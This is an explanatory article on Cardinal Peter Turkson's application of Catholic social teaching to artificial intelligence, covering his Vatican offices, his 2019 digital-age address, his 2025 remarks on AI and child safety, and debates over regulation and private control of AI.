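# Cardinal Peter Turkson on artificial intelligence and human dignity

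## Who is Cardinal Turkson, and which Catholic ideas does he apply to AI?

Peter Kodwo Appiah Turkson, born in Ghana in 1948, is a Catholic cardinal and the chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences, two bodies of scholars that advise the pope. He has spoken publicly about digital technology and artificial intelligence (AI) since at least 2019. His training is in Scripture, but he applies Catholic social teaching to the subject. This is the Church's teaching on society, work, economics and politics, developed since 1891, mainly in papal letters.

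### His offices

The dates here come from the Holy See Press Office's biography, *TURKSON Card. Peter Kodwo Appiah*. Turkson studied at the Pontifical Biblical Institute in Rome and became archbishop of Cape Coast in 1992. John Paul II made him a cardinal in 2003. In October 2009 he became president of the Pontifical Council for Justice and Peace, then the Vatican's office for social questions. Pope Francis merged that council with several others into a new Vatican department, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development. Francis named Turkson its first prefect on 31 August 2016, and it began work on 1 January 2017. Turkson has been prefect emeritus since 1 January 2022. On 4 April 2022 Francis appointed him chancellor of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences and the Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences.

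He still held the post in autumn 2026. In *To the Members of the Pontifical Academy of Sciences*, an address of 24 September, Leo XIV (2026) thanked "the Chancellor, Cardinal Turkson" for helping to organize that year's plenary session. GCatholic's directory entry *Pontifical Academy of Social Sciences* lists him as chancellor of that academy from 2022, with no end date.

Turkson's change of office matters when reading him. In 2019 he headed a department devoted to the Church's social concerns. Since 2022 he has been chancellor of two learned societies, a post whose standing is easy to overrate. Bordoni (2022), in *Cardinal Turkson Chancellor for Pontifical Academies for Sciences and Social Sciences*, reported for Vatican News that Francis had chosen him "to head" the two bodies. That wording is imprecise, because each Academy has its own president: Joachim von Braun at the Academy of Sciences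 and, since March 2023, Sister Helen Alford at the Academy of Social Sciences. INTERS's encyclopedia article *Pontifical Academy of Sciences* (2002) explains that the president governs with help from a scientific council and the chancellor. The chancellor is an academician because of his post, whereas ordinary members are elected for their scientific work. He runs the office behind the meetings, and perhaps the plainest description of the job is "chancellery director", the title an older Holy See page gives Turkson's predecessor.

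### What the Academies can and cannot decide

The Academy of Sciences traces its origins to a Roman society founded in 1603, to which Galileo belonged, and Pius XI refounded it in 1936. According to INTERS, it has freedom of research and sets its own programme, and its members come from every race and religion. They elect new colleagues on scientific merit, though the pope makes the appointments. Its statutes allow it to hold plenary sessions, organize meetings on scientific and technical problems, promote research relevant to moral and social questions, and publish the results.

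John Paul II founded the Academy of Social Sciences in 1994 with a different purpose. The first article of its statutes, as quoted on the Holy See page, commits it to studying the social sciences "in the light of the social doctrine of the Church." When the jurist Christoph Engel joined, the Max Planck Institute for Research on Collective Goods' *Christoph Engel Formally Inaugurated as a Member of the Pontifical Academy* (2024) described the academy's aim as offering the Church material for developing its social teaching.

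The Academies can convene people and advise the pope, including on AI. In March 2025, the Academy of Sciences held a three-day conference on AI and children. The Academies cannot define doctrine, make Church law or bind Catholics to a view about a technology, and they have no authority over companies or governments. Any influence they have depends on who comes to the meetings and whether a pope takes up the findings.

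### Five ideas from Catholic social teaching

Turkson judges technology by human dignity, the common good and integral human development. His position is hard to understand without two other ideas from Catholic tradition, subsidiarity and the technocratic paradigm.

Human dignity is the worth that every person has by being human, regardless of achievement or failure. Its scriptural root is the verse in Genesis that says God created human beings in his own image. The fullest recent treatment is *Dignitas infinita*, a 2024 declaration by the Vatican's doctrinal department. It distinguishes the dignity a person has by existing from moral dignity, which people can forfeit by acting badly. Pope Francis described the first kind in a message that the Church Times reported, saying that every human being has dignity "by simply existing".

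This distinction applies to programs that score loan applicants on their past conduct. The score may summarise that conduct accurately, but dignity in the first sense does not depend on conduct. Francis drew the practical conclusion in March 2023, in an address to the Minerva Dialogues, a series of meetings in Rome between Church representatives and technology specialists. He objected to using people's past behaviour to deny them the chance to change (Holy See, 2023).

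*Gaudium et spes* (1965), the Second Vatican Council's document on the Church in the modern world, gives the standard definition of the common good as the social conditions that allow all people, as groups and as individuals, to flourish. Total welfare can rise while some people lose, but that gain does not count as the common good if it shuts those people out of the conditions they need. An AI service might be useful to each of its customers and still fail this test, for example if three firms own it and set the terms on which hospitals and schools can use it. Francis raised a similar concern in a June 2024 speech to a Catholic foundation on economics, when he called for rules "capable of limiting the monopolizing power of a few" (Holy See Press Office, 2024).

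Integral human development is development of the whole person and of every person, as opposed to economic growth alone. The phrase goes back to Paul VI's letter *Populorum progressio* (1967), and Francis put it into the name of Turkson's department. Turkson used it again in September 2026, at the launch of a 1.5-megawatt solar project for a Catholic university in Abuja. He said that the installation met concrete needs "while promoting integral human development", according to Catholic World Report's *Catholic cardinal highlights technology’s role in transforming Africa’s resources* (2026). To apply the idea to AI, suppose that a foreign company opens a centre in a poor town where people label images to train AI systems. If wages rise but the workers learn nothing they can use elsewhere and spend their days looking at violent pictures, this is not integral human development in Paul VI's sense.

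Subsidiarity is the principle that larger bodies should support smaller ones and not take over what the smaller ones can do themselves. Pius XI gave it its classic form in *Quadragesimo anno* (1931). Under this principle, an education ministry can pay for marking software and check that it protects pupils' data, but it should leave teachers free to overrule the software. If the ministry made the software's marks final, it would be taking over something teachers could do.

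Subsidiarity also supports larger bodies where a task exceeds what smaller ones can manage, so it is not simply a preference for small government. John XXIII applied the principle to relations between states and a world authority in *Pacem in terris* (1963). Turkson's Council for Justice and Peace did the same in a 2011 note on finance, which called for a global public authority that would respect subsidiarity. Someone who thinks that no single country can supervise the largest AI developers could argue for an international regulator on the same ground. The dispute would then be over whether a single country can supervise them.

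Pope Francis used the term "technocratic paradigm" for the habit of treating everything as material for technical control and efficiency. He described it in the third chapter of *Laudato si'* (2015), his encyclical on the environment, which Turkson helped present at the Vatican. Francis praises medicine and engineering in the same chapter, but he objects to assuming that because a method works on some things, it is the way to deal with everything. For example, engineers at a video platform can measure minutes watched, so they tune the system to raise that number, and after a while nobody at the firm asks whether the viewers are better off. Leo XIV made a related point to the Academy of Sciences in September 2026, when he said that every technology reflects some understanding of the human person. The remark was Leo's own, though Turkson was in office at the time and Leo had just thanked him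 by name.

### How much authority each text has

Catholics do not owe the same response to every Vatican statement. This matters for Turkson because he, two popes and several Vatican departments have all spoken about AI in similar language.

A cardinal's speech ranks lowest in formal authority. A bishop has the authority to teach in his own diocese, but Turkson, as archbishop emeritus of Cape Coast, no longer has one. Cardinals advise the pope and, if under 80, elect the next one, but their rank doesn't give them authority to teach the whole Church. The weight of Turkson's speeches on AI therefore depends on his reasoning and on the authority of the sources he quotes. If he quotes an encyclical, its authority doesn't extend to the way he applies it.

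A statement from one of the Academies draws its authority from expertise. Many of the scientists who contribute are not Catholic, so it can hardly be an act of Church teaching. A Catholic who disagrees with one needs better evidence but is not disobeying the Church.

The Holy See's *Antiqua et nova* carries more authority. Two Vatican departments, one for doctrine and one for culture and education, issued this note on artificial and human intelligence in January 2025, and Pope Francis approved it and ordered its publication. Under Church rules, a document from the doctrinal department that the pope has expressly approved shares in his ordinary teaching authority. The note is meant especially for those who hand on the faith, such as parents, teachers and bishops, but also for anyone who thinks technology should serve the person and the common good. Turkson's biography lists him as a member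 of the doctrinal department, but membership alone does not make him one of the note's drafters or justify attributing its views to him.

An encyclical is a papal letter of high teaching authority addressed to the Church and often to everyone, and it ranks above the other three. *Magnifica humanitas*, Leo XIV's first, is dated 15 May 2026, 135 years to the day after Leo XIII's *Rerum novarum*, the letter on industrial labour that began modern Catholic social teaching. Leo XIV (2026) drew the parallel when he presented the text on 25 May, recalling Leo XIII's attention to factory workers and their uprooted families. The Second Vatican Council asked Catholics to give a pope's ordinary teaching a "religious submission of mind and will", even where he does not speak infallibly. But an encyclical on society mixes principles with judgments about facts, and those judgments can be mistaken or go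 out of date. For example, it is a principle that people have a dignity no machine confers, but how much electricity data centres use is a factual question that only measurement can settle.

Turkson gave his 2019 address more than five years before *Antiqua et nova* and nearly seven before *Magnifica humanitas*, so he cannot have been applying either document. Where the address agrees with them, it is probably because all three draw on the same older texts.

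### The Vatican commission on AI

On 3 May 2026, Leo XIV also approved an Inter-Dicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence. Its founding document, *Rescriptum ex Audientia Sanctissimi* (Czerny, 2026), is a rescript, the written record of a decision that the pope gave in an audience. Czerny signed it as prefect of Turkson's former department. The commission has seven member institutions: Turkson's two academies, the Pontifical Academy for Life, and the four dicasteries for doctrine, culture and education, communication, and integral human development.

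The head of each institution appoints one representative. The department for integral human development coordinates the work for the first year, which may be renewed. The pope then assigns the task to one of the seven institutions for a year. The coordinator helps the members work together and exchange information, including on how the Vatican itself uses AI. Czerny mentions no power to issue doctrine or to direct what the member bodies do. Three other offices, including the Secretariat of State, take part as observers, according to the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's notice *Pope Leo XIV*.

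Representatives of all seven bodies first met on 17 June 2026. *The Interdicasterial Commission on Artificial Intelligence Meets for the First Time* (2026), from the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, lists a survey of existing projects and guidelines for AI use inside the Holy See as possible first steps. Sister Alessandra Smerilli has since replaced Czerny as prefect and entrusted him with coordinating the commission. By November, the news service behind Catholic Culture's *Cardinal Czerny warns of ‘new forms of slavery’ in AI age* was calling him the commission's president.

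Both of Turkson's Academies thus have a seat, but it is unclear whether he fills one of them. Czerny named no representatives in the rescript, and the dicastery's two accounts identify nobody from either Academy, so his chancellorship is not evidence that he is a member.

### His statements by date

- **2019.** An address on digital technology, which he gave as prefect. This is a set speech, and the earliest item in the record.
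- **20 March 2025.** Remarks at a press conference on AI and children. The Holy See Press Office's *Notice of Press Conference* (2025) lists him first among four speakers and promises a livestream, but includes no text of what he said.
- **3 September 2026.** An interview with the news agency ACI Africa in Abuja, which survives as a press report in Catholic World Report. He spoke about solar energy and technology in general, so it bears on his view of AI only indirectly.

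## How does he argue from human dignity to the right use of technology?

Turkson set out his view of digital technology most systematically on 26 September 2019, when he opened a three-day seminar in Rome called "The Common Good in the Digital Age". His department, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development, organized it with the Pontifical Council for Culture. The dicastery's announcement two days earlier, *The Common Good in the Digital Age* (2019), cited recent developments in digital technology, "especially concerning artificial intelligence". Turkson's address deals with digital technology in general, so applying it to AI is an inference, though a small one given the occasion.

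In a second notice under the same title, the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development reported that about 100 participants met at the Jesuits' headquarters. According to Reuters' *Pope urges Silicon Valley to avoid slide towards new 'barbarism'* (2019), they included executives from Facebook, Mozilla and Western Digital, as well as Nobel laureates, government regulators, venture capitalists and Catholic ethicists. Crux's *Pope warns of new barbarism in age of artificial intelligence* (2019) lists the themes as the future of work, peacebuilding and warfare, and new horizons for the common good. Vatican News' *Pope addresses ethical challenges of technological progress* (2019) reports that Cardinal Gianfranco Ravasi, who headed the Council for Culture, told Pope Francis the discussions had also covered blockchain and transhumanism. The organizers wanted people of any faith or none,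 so Turkson could not persuade the participants by citing popes.

### The steps of the address

Turkson began by citing Benedict XVI's *Caritas in veritate* (2009), which says that an ever more globalized society "makes us neighbours but does not make us brothers" (quoted by Catholic Online). Lyman (2019), in *Here's What Happened When Reid Hoffman and Other Tech Bigwigs Went to …*, quotes Turkson as wishing that technology would make people "brothers and sisters" as well as neighbours. Connecting people therefore has little moral value by itself, since two strangers can exchange messages every day and feel no duty to each other.

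He went on to say that the digital age rests on a new tool, and that a tool raises the question of how people should use it. He therefore did not judge the technology itself good or bad. He acknowledged its benefits and then named three challenges that come with them. The first is unequal access. In a keynote at Santa Clara University in November 2015, excerpted as *Laudato Si’ in Silicon Valley* (Turkson, 2016), he had already asked how to close "the digital divide and the data gap". The second is the "ironclad logic" of technology, a phrase from *Laudato si'*. The third is the future of work, peace and community, which is close to the seminar's list of themes.

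From this he concluded that people need a basic ethical consensus. According to Crux, he hoped that by "walking together", his explanation of the word "synod", the seminar's participants might find "some guidelines" for putting technology at the service of the whole person and of all people. He did not expect the seminar to produce a finished code.

The link to dignity is clearest in a short video he made for the seminar. If dignity is common to all humanity, he said there, then protecting everyone's dignity and development becomes "the frame for the common good". The video and the address together give an argument that runs roughly as follows:

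1. Every human being has the same dignity.
2. So the common good requires protecting the dignity and development of everyone.
3. Digital technology is a tool, and people decide how to use a tool.
4. They use it rightly when it serves the common good.
5. Unequal access, technology's own logic, and upheaval in work, peace and community can all turn it away from the common good.
6. So people need a basic ethical consensus on its use.

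The move from 1 to 2 needs a further premise. If everyone has dignity, nobody may treat a stranger as worthless, but it does not follow that anybody must help the stranger to develop. Brotherhood supplies that duty, since brothers and sisters owe each other more than non-interference. However, Benedict held that reason can grasp human equality but cannot establish brotherhood, which he traced to God. A listener who does not share that belief might accept the first premise without the second. Turkson could reasonably answer by citing the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, whose first article says that people are equal in dignity and should treat each other "in a spirit of brotherhood". Governments of many religions and none have endorsed that principle, whatever its ultimate basis.

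### What Francis told the participants

Pope Francis received the group the next day and spoke about AI by name. In *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to the Participants in the Seminar*, Francis (2019) said that robots could spare people dangerous and repetitive work, or they could serve only to raise profits and put thousands out of a job. AI, he said, could give people better access to reliable information, or it could spread false data and manipulate the opinions of millions. He warned that if technological progress became an enemy of the common good, society would regress to "a form of barbarism" in which the strongest make the law.

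The remark that the common good "cannot be separated from the specific good of each individual" matters more to Turkson's argument than the one about barbarism, which made the newspaper headlines. It makes step 2 stricter, because benefits to many people then cannot make up for the ruin of a few. He also admitted that specialists from so many fields would find it hard to define principles in a language they could all accept.

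### An illustration from the workplace

Turkson did not discuss the following hypothetical example. A company sends 300 carers to the homes of elderly people. It buys an AI system that draws up the shifts and rates each carer on punctuality and visits completed per day.

Steps 3 and 4 concern the company's purpose in using the system. The system could cut the time carers spend driving and give them steadier hours, or it could squeeze two more visits into each day. Turkson's three challenges then serve as a checklist. On access, managers can see every rating, while carers can see only tomorrow's shifts. On "logic", the system counts ten minutes' talk with a lonely client as lateness, so carers learn to leave, although nobody at the company ever decided that conversation was worthless. On community, carers who used to meet at a morning handover now get their instructions by phone and hardly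 know each other.

A basic consensus here might be a short agreement between the company, the carers and the clients' families. It could require two weeks' notice of shifts and count conversation as part of the job. Francis's condition also applies, so a rise in average staff satisfaction would not resolve the complaint of one carer who gets shifts at six in the morning and ten at night. Good pay would not settle everything either. In *Laudato Si’*, Francis (2015) describes work as a place where people should develop their talents and relate to others, and a rota can prevent that even if wages stay the same.

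### Is digital technology a tool?

Step 3 is the weakest of the six. The word "tool" suggests that users decide what technology does, but they decide less if it has an "ironclad logic". Turkson cited paragraph 107 of *Laudato si'* for that phrase, which is in paragraph 108, and both paragraphs conflict with the view of technology as a tool. In 107 Francis writes that technological products "are not neutral". In 108 he calls the idea of employing technology as a mere instrument "nowadays inconceivable".

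In *Two Things to Know about Laudato Si’ and Technology*, Caccamo (2015), who teaches technology ethics, argued that Vatican writers had long treated technologies as neutral instruments and judged only what people did with them. In a 1997 document on advertising, for example, the Vatican called it a tool that people can use well or badly. Caccamo likened that approach to the slogan that guns don't kill people, and read *Laudato si'* as a distinct break with it. If Caccamo is right, Turkson's address contains both the old view and the new one.

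The objection has since become harder to avoid. In *Address by Anna Rowlands*, a speech at the presentation of Leo XIV's encyclical, Rowlands (2026) denied that today's technologies embody neutral worldviews. She said they are "not mere tools" because they carry cultures and "bear moral architectures". Leo argues similarly in *Magnifica humanitas* (2026) that a system whose design treats some lives as less worthy is not merely a tool "to be used well", because the damage is already in its criteria. At the care company, for example, a manager who resolves to use the ratings gently still receives a list that ranks carers by speed.

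Neither Rowlands nor Leo was answering Turkson, and the best defence of him is that a tool need not be neutral. Rowlands also calls these technologies tools, but ones that carry cultures. People make a tool for some purpose, and it can pull its users towards that purpose while leaving them room to resist. Francis agreed, writing a few paragraphs after the passage on ironclad logic that "we have the freedom needed to limit and direct technology". Turkson's department chose that quotation for the summary of a follow-up conference in December 2021, and the Dicastery for Promoting Integral Human Development's *Promoting Integral Human Development and Peace in the Digital Age* (2021) lists him as the conference's first speaker.

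Turkson had made similar points earlier at Santa Clara, where he spoke of the largely hidden power that technology gives to those who control it and suggested that Silicon Valley had "far too little critical thinking about technology". He asked the university to help examine new technologies "as they are created and applied", which covers their design as well as their use. According to the magazine America, he also passed on the pope's worry that people who live through digital tools may learn less about how to live wisely, which implies that tools can change the people who use them.

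So the defence succeeds only if step 3 changes to recognise that people decide how to design a tool as well as how to use it, and that sometimes they should decide not to build it. Turkson's argument also requires the logic of technology to be a real concern that an ethical agreement can still restrain. If that logic were ironclad, step 6 would be pointless. *Vatican summit highlights dangers in tech revolution* (Duncan, 2019) reports that Reid Hoffman, the co-founder of LinkedIn, told the seminar that competition is fierce and that the first company with a new product "tends to win the market". On that account, much of the pressure comes from rivalry between firms, and people can change the terms on which firms compete, which gives some reason to think the logic is not ironclad.

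Turkson can most easily call a technology a tool when it has one plain purpose and the people who need it can see whether it works. He discussed one such technology in Abuja in September 2026, at the launch of the solar project for Veritas University. "God created cotton; God did not create a vest," he told ACI Africa, in an interview carried by Catholic World Report. People likewise make furniture from the trees God provides and turn the sunlight he provides into power for a campus. Turkson said the installation would replace expensive diesel generation, and he wanted the benefits to reach local churches across Africa. On this favourable side of his view, technology continues the work of creation, and here it also helps with unequal access.

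Even so, he did not call the solar panel itself a gift from God. Caccamo notes that older Vatican texts called inventions gifts from God, whereas *Laudato si'* credits them to a God-given human creativity that can go wrong. Turkson's example of the cotton and the vest fits the newer account. Everything God created was good, he said, but once it comes into human hands "we make it very good or very bad". Solar panels give students light to study by but do not rank them, so his enthusiasm for the panels is little evidence of how he would judge a system that ranks students.

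### When goods conflict

Suppose the care company has fixed its software. Its clients still need help getting up at six and going to bed at ten, and its carers still need sleep and evenings with their children. Both groups' claims rest on the same dignity, so the company can't use dignity to rank them. Step 2 requires the company to protect everyone but includes no guidance for when it can't fully do so.

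A consensus may not help much either. According to Duncan, Bishop Paul Tighe of the Council for Culture told the seminar that pursuing the common good requires a common understanding of what is good for human beings. He offered the Catholic tradition of natural moral law, which holds that reason can discover basic moral principles without revelation. Mitchell Baker, then chairwoman of Mozilla, expected something more general, since no set of guidelines would match "the exact traditions of any one of us". Baker is surely right about what a mixed group can agree on, but the more general the agreement, the less guidance it gives on the ten o'clock visit.

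Turkson's best reply is in the Santa Clara keynote rather than the address. There he described a dialogue based on several principles, including solidarity, subsidiarity and the preferential option for the poor, which gives priority to the needs of those who have least, and said that particular interests must not "hijack the negotiations". Under these principles, a carer's sleep comes before the owners' profit margin, and the company may not give all the bad hours to the workers least able to complain. The principles also bring carers and clients into the discussion. They rule out many rotas but don't select one, because the carers are poor, the clients are frail, and the option for the poor applies to both. Somebody still has to use judgment. This seems a tolerable result for a moral argument, since one that claimed to settle every rota would be hard to believe, but it means that shared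 dignity gives Turkson limits and priorities without determining which rota to choose.

An ethical consensus would also have to come with the technical means to act on it quickly. Gavin Corn, Facebook's director of cybersecurity, who came in a personal capacity, described the company's attempt to remove a live video of the 2019 mosque shootings in Christchurch. "In this case, there wasn't a moral question," Lyman quotes him as saying, because everyone wanted the video gone. Facebook blocked 1.5 million copies in the first 24 hours, 1.2 million of them during upload, but users had made about 900 altered versions to get past its algorithms, and the video still spread.

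Turkson still believes in consensus. In early November 2026, he called for a new global ethic at a graduation ceremony of the Catholic University of Ghana, where he is also chancellor. According to the Ghanaian Times' *Cardinal Turkson calls for new global ethical framework* (2026), his reasons were the erosion of moral values and the destruction of the environment. The report does not mention AI.

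## Whom does he hold responsible for AI?

At a Vatican press conference on AI and children on 20 March 2025, Turkson named the people who build AI systems, the Church, and governments as those who should act on an ethical consensus about AI. His remarks are known from news reports, which differ in some of their wording.

The press conference introduced a meeting on the risks and opportunities of AI for children. According to the Holy See Press Office, the Academy of Sciences organized it with the World Childhood Foundation, a Swedish charity, and the Institute of Anthropology at the Pontifical Gregorian University, which works on safeguarding. Turkson spoke alongside Joachim von Braun, the academy's president; Father Hans Zollner, the institute's director; and Britta Holmberg, the foundation's deputy secretary general.

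USCCB's *Speakers* (2025), a Catholic News Service story on the US bishops' website, repeats the conference programme's list of dangers. Offenders can use AI to make and distribute child sexual abuse material, groom children online and help traffic people. Adults can also monitor a child so closely that they violate the child's privacy and dignity. Von Braun said AI lets abusers work "at scale", multiplying crimes and victims quickly. Zollner added bullying and sextortion, which is blackmail with sexual images. Holmberg insisted that technology also has to be part of the solution, for example by reaching the children most at risk.

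### What developers owe

Turkson wanted to deal with these dangers early. He said the academy and its partners were promoting ethically compliant models and data rather than going after AI systems "like a firehose after they are already created", according to a Catholic News Agency story carried by Catholic World Report, *Experts champion Catholic Church’s role to promote child safety in AI sphere* (2025).

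The comparison works well for abuse images. If a company removes sexual material from the data before training, its model will be much worse at producing such pictures. If the company waits until after release, users may already have copies of the model, and moderators have to remove the pictures one by one. Facebook was doing this kind of after-the-fact moderation in 2019 when it searched for altered copies of the Christchurch video.

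"Algorethics" is the Vatican's term for building ethical principles into the design of algorithms. *Chiesa cattolica e intelligenza artificiale*, an Italian law-journal article, treats the Rome Call for AI Ethics, a 2020 statement of principles, as the groundwork for algorethics. Engineers making a chatbot that helps twelve-year-olds with homework, for example, would have to turn respect for the child's dignity into something they can build and test. They might decide not to train the chatbot to prolong conversations. They might also have testers pose as children, and hold back the release if the chatbot asks any of them for a photograph or suggests keeping a secret from parents. Von Braun remarked that asking mathematicians and computer scientists to follow ethical rules at all was new.

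Turkson did not think algorethics was enough. Giribaldi, in *Vatican to host event on ‘Risks and Opportunities of AI for children'* (2025), reported for Vatican News that he also wanted a debate about the responsibilities of individual states. None of the reports gives his reasons at any length, but the programme's list of dangers suggests one. It includes both grooming and excessive monitoring, and software may have to read a child's private messages to catch an adult grooming the child. Engineers can build a messaging service with or without scanning, but they have no mandate to decide for every family in a country how much privacy children should give up for safety.

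Zollner gave a blunter reason, saying that technology companies make "enormous mountains of money" and invest less in young people's safety than they could. Leo XIV has since said that an exclusively ethical approach to AI is not enough. In remarks quoted in USCCB's *Pope will show an ethical code for AI is not enough* (2026), he asked for an account of what a human being is, to support the ethics. Turkson made a different, political point in March 2025, that someone outside the industry should have a say.

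### The Minerva Dialogues

Turkson described the Church's role as persuasion. He said church members were already working with scientists and AI practitioners "from Silicon Valley" who come to Rome for the Minerva Dialogues. According to the USCCB story, he said these scientists and practitioners can "influence their colleagues in the development of these models" when they return to work.

Christian Today's *The Catholic Church wants to have a say* names Eric Salobir, a Dominican priest, as the founder of the Minerva Dialogues and the monastery of Santa Maria sopra Minerva as their meeting place. The group has no website and follows the Chatham House Rule, under which participants may repeat what they heard but not who said it. Francis (2023), in *Address of His Holiness Pope Francis to Participants in the "Minerva Dialogues"*, listed the participants as scientists, engineers, business leaders,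 lawyers and philosophers, together with Vatican officials, theologians and ethicists. Governments also have some contact with the meetings. Bouverot (2025), in *The Vatican's Voice of Reason on AI*, described taking part that October while serving as France's special envoy for AI.

For the dialogues to change a model, a guest must leave Rome persuaded and have enough standing at work to persuade others, and the change must then survive commercial pressure. Confidentiality probably helps at the start, because an engineer can admit doubts about an employer's product, but it also prevents outsiders from checking whether any product changed afterwards. The recorded influence is instead on the Vatican, where the dialogues first raised AI seriously with officials, as Bishop Paul Tighe told Green in an interview in *The Vatican and Artificial Intelligence*.

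An article in The Times, excerpted by TORCH, Oxford's humanities research centre, concluded that Vatican warnings had so far not changed what American technology leaders do. An outsider cannot know that much about confidential meetings, but the burden of proof is on those who claim the warnings had an effect.

Turkson did not rely on dialogue alone, so his case is weakened less than one might expect if the sceptics are right. An engineer persuaded in Rome to act responsibly cannot stop a rival firm from releasing the unsafe version first, and Reid Hoffman had told the 2019 seminar how big an advantage going first is. A law that binds every firm removes some of that advantage. Francis raised the problem with the Minerva participants in 2023, asking whether national and international institutions were able to hold technology companies accountable. If persuasion is weak, that is a reason to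 do what Turkson asked for next.

### What "in private hands" means

Turkson said that AI should not remain solely "in private hands". Giribaldi quotes only those three words and paraphrases the rest, including what he said about states. Catholic News Service paraphrases him as saying that industry alone must not control what AI does and that governments must also address its use. Esparza (2025) quotes a different phrase, "entirely in the hands of industries", in *Vatican calls for AI regulation to protect children*, written for the Catholic site Aleteia. The Catholic News Agency story omits the remark.

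Any single word here is weak evidence, because the reports also differ on simpler matters. Giribaldi reports Holmberg as saying that one in five girls and one in seven boys have suffered violence on the internet, but in the USCCB story's direct quotation she is speaking of child sexual abuse in general. Von Braun wanted the Church to set up councils of AI experts, one for each national bishops' conference according to Catholic News Service and one for each diocese according to Catholic News Agency. Radio Veritas Asia's *Vatican hosts conference on Artificial Intelligence and child protection* credits Turkson with calling for regulation that puts children's safety, privacy and dignity first. Giribaldi had given those three as the aims of the event, and the Radio Veritas Asia article follows Giribaldi's account so closely that it hardly counts as separate evidence.

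But the three main versions of the remark all contain a limiting word, either "solely", "only" or "entirely". Turkson was objecting to exclusive control by industry, an objection that is compatible with companies owning AI. Vatican News dropped the word from its English subheading, "AI should not remain in private hands", which made him sound like an advocate of nationalization. A longer Spanish version of the report, reprinted by Periódico Avenida (2025), keeps "sólo" in the same place.

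He could have wanted at least three different things, which the homework chatbot can illustrate. Under regulation, the company owns the chatbot and the law requires tests before children use it. Under public ownership, an education ministry runs its own chatbot. Under public participation, parents, teachers and people who suffered abuse online help write the rules, whoever owns the product.

The strongest evidence concerns regulation. Catholic News Service reports that Turkson called on governments to address the use of AI, and the Spanish version adds that he wanted to develop regulatory models to share with bishops' conferences around the world. Bishops' conferences do not pass laws, so he may have meant rules for Catholic schools and parishes, or proposals that bishops could press on their governments. His mention of individual states also fits Francis's message for the 2024 World Day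 of Peace (Diocese of San Miniato, 2023), in which Francis wrote that sovereign states have a responsibility to regulate AI use within their borders and that international organizations can play a decisive role alongside them.

Participation also has some support, since the Spanish version says the conference would draw on the testimony of people who had suffered abuse online. No report suggests that Turkson proposed public ownership, although Catholic teaching would have allowed him to. In *Quadragesimo anno*, Pius XI accepted that the state may reserve to itself kinds of property that carry "a dominating power so great" that private ownership would endanger the general welfare, and someone could make that case about the largest AI models.

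Leo XIV took up concentrated digital power fourteen months later, in paragraph 96 of *Magnifica humanitas*. According to The Next Web's *Pope Leo’s first encyclical reads as tech regulation as much as theology*, Leo argues that AI without enforceable limits will concentrate power in a few firms. His remedies include "robust legal frameworks, independent oversight, informed users", which amounts to regulation with some participation. PBS News' *Pope calls for robust regulation of AI in manifesto* (2026) reported that he also wants developers to work for the common good rather than profit.

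Leo's concern about concentrated power over AI is close to Turkson's division of duties, but it differs from Turkson's complaint that AI is in private hands. If fifty companies controlled AI and no government had any say, power would be fairly spread out and Turkson's objection would still stand. If a single state-owned firm controlled all of it, AI would no longer be in private hands, but power would be more concentrated than it is now. Leo's concern covers this second case, which Turkson's wording misses. It can't settle what Turkson meant in 2025, because Turkson spoke before Leo became pope.

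### Governments can abuse AI too

A government that makes messaging services scan for abuse images can use the same system to find jokes about the president. Anyone who asks states to take more responsibility for AI therefore has to say what will restrain them, and the reports of Turkson's remarks don't mention any restraints.

In Turkson's Catholic tradition, human dignity limits what a state may do to a person even for a good end, and subsidiarity keeps the state from taking over what families and schools can do for themselves. Cardinal Pietro Parolin, the Vatican's secretary of state, appealed to subsidiarity at the same conference the next day. In the account that Periódico Avenida reprinted, he wanted users, families, civil society, companies, governments and international organizations each to work at the appropriate level. On that view, parents decide when a child gets a phone, schools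 choose their own software, and the state does what neither can, such as inspecting a model before release or pursuing a trafficker across a border.

Principles of this kind restrain only a government that accepts them. Citizens under other governments need courts and regulators with the power to refuse a ministry. Leo calls for such independent oversight, but the reports of Turkson's remarks don't mention it. Turkson's objection to exclusive control still helps somewhat, because if it is wrong for any one party to have exclusive control of a technology that affects everybody, it is wrong for a ministry to have it.

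### How far states have acted

Some binding rules already existed when Turkson spoke, including the European Union's AI Act, which had been in force since 1 August 2024. Brando Benifei, who had steered the Act through the European Parliament, took part in the conference. According to *Magnifica Humanitas – Pope Leo’s Take on Intelligence* (2026), a commentary on the website Security Boulevard, the Act classifies AI systems by risk, prohibits some practices, and imposes duties on high-risk systems, including data governance and human oversight.

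Von Braun must therefore have meant another law when he said that draft EU legislation had been stuck for two years. Giribaldi does not name it, but it may well be the regulation on child sexual abuse that the European Commission proposed in 2022, which divided governments because it could require services to scan private messages. If so, the conflict between catching groomers and respecting children's privacy had stopped legislators as well as engineers.

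International agreement has come more slowly. The Catholic Herald's *Cardinal Parolin on AI* reported that Parolin was still calling for cooperation between countries on AI in September 2026. Before Turkson spoke, sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had agreed to the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. Each promised to publish a safety framework and to define which risks from its models it would consider intolerable. The commitments are voluntary, and each company sets its own thresholds.

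The Seoul commitments are a small step compared with what Turkson asked for. They let the industry decide how much risk is too much, and they set no penalty for a company that breaks its promise. Neither they nor the European law does much for a child in Accra who uses a chatbot made in California. The law helps only if the company sells everyone the version it made for Europe, and the commitments help only if the company made them and keeps them. Ghana could pass its own law, as Turkson's appeal to individual states implies, but a company that dislikes the law can leave such a small market at little cost.

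## May a machine judge in a person's place?

Turkson has left very little on whether some jobs should go to a machine at all, which is a separate question from how well a machine does its job, the concern of laws and safety tests. He treats technology as a tool for protecting everyone's dignity, which implies that people direct machines, but no known text of his discusses whether a machine may decide who gets parole or who loses a home. Readers can only infer his view from the tradition in which he works, including Vatican documents that do address the question.

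### Turkson at three Academy events

Turkson had a speaking part at three Vatican meetings where the question might have come up. One was a conference on human flourishing and technology at the Academy of Sciences' headquarters on 23 May 2024. The programme on the website of Humanity 2.0, a nonprofit devoted to the same theme, lists him for a fifteen-minute opening address. *Tech leaders discuss AI and well-being at Vatican conference* (McLellan, 2024), a Catholic News Service report on the event, has a photo caption describing Turkson as speaking to the participants, but it quotes only other people. One of them, the philosopher Father Philip Larrey, explained how delegation happens, saying that people keep widening the freedom they allow AI systems because the systems do their assigned work well.

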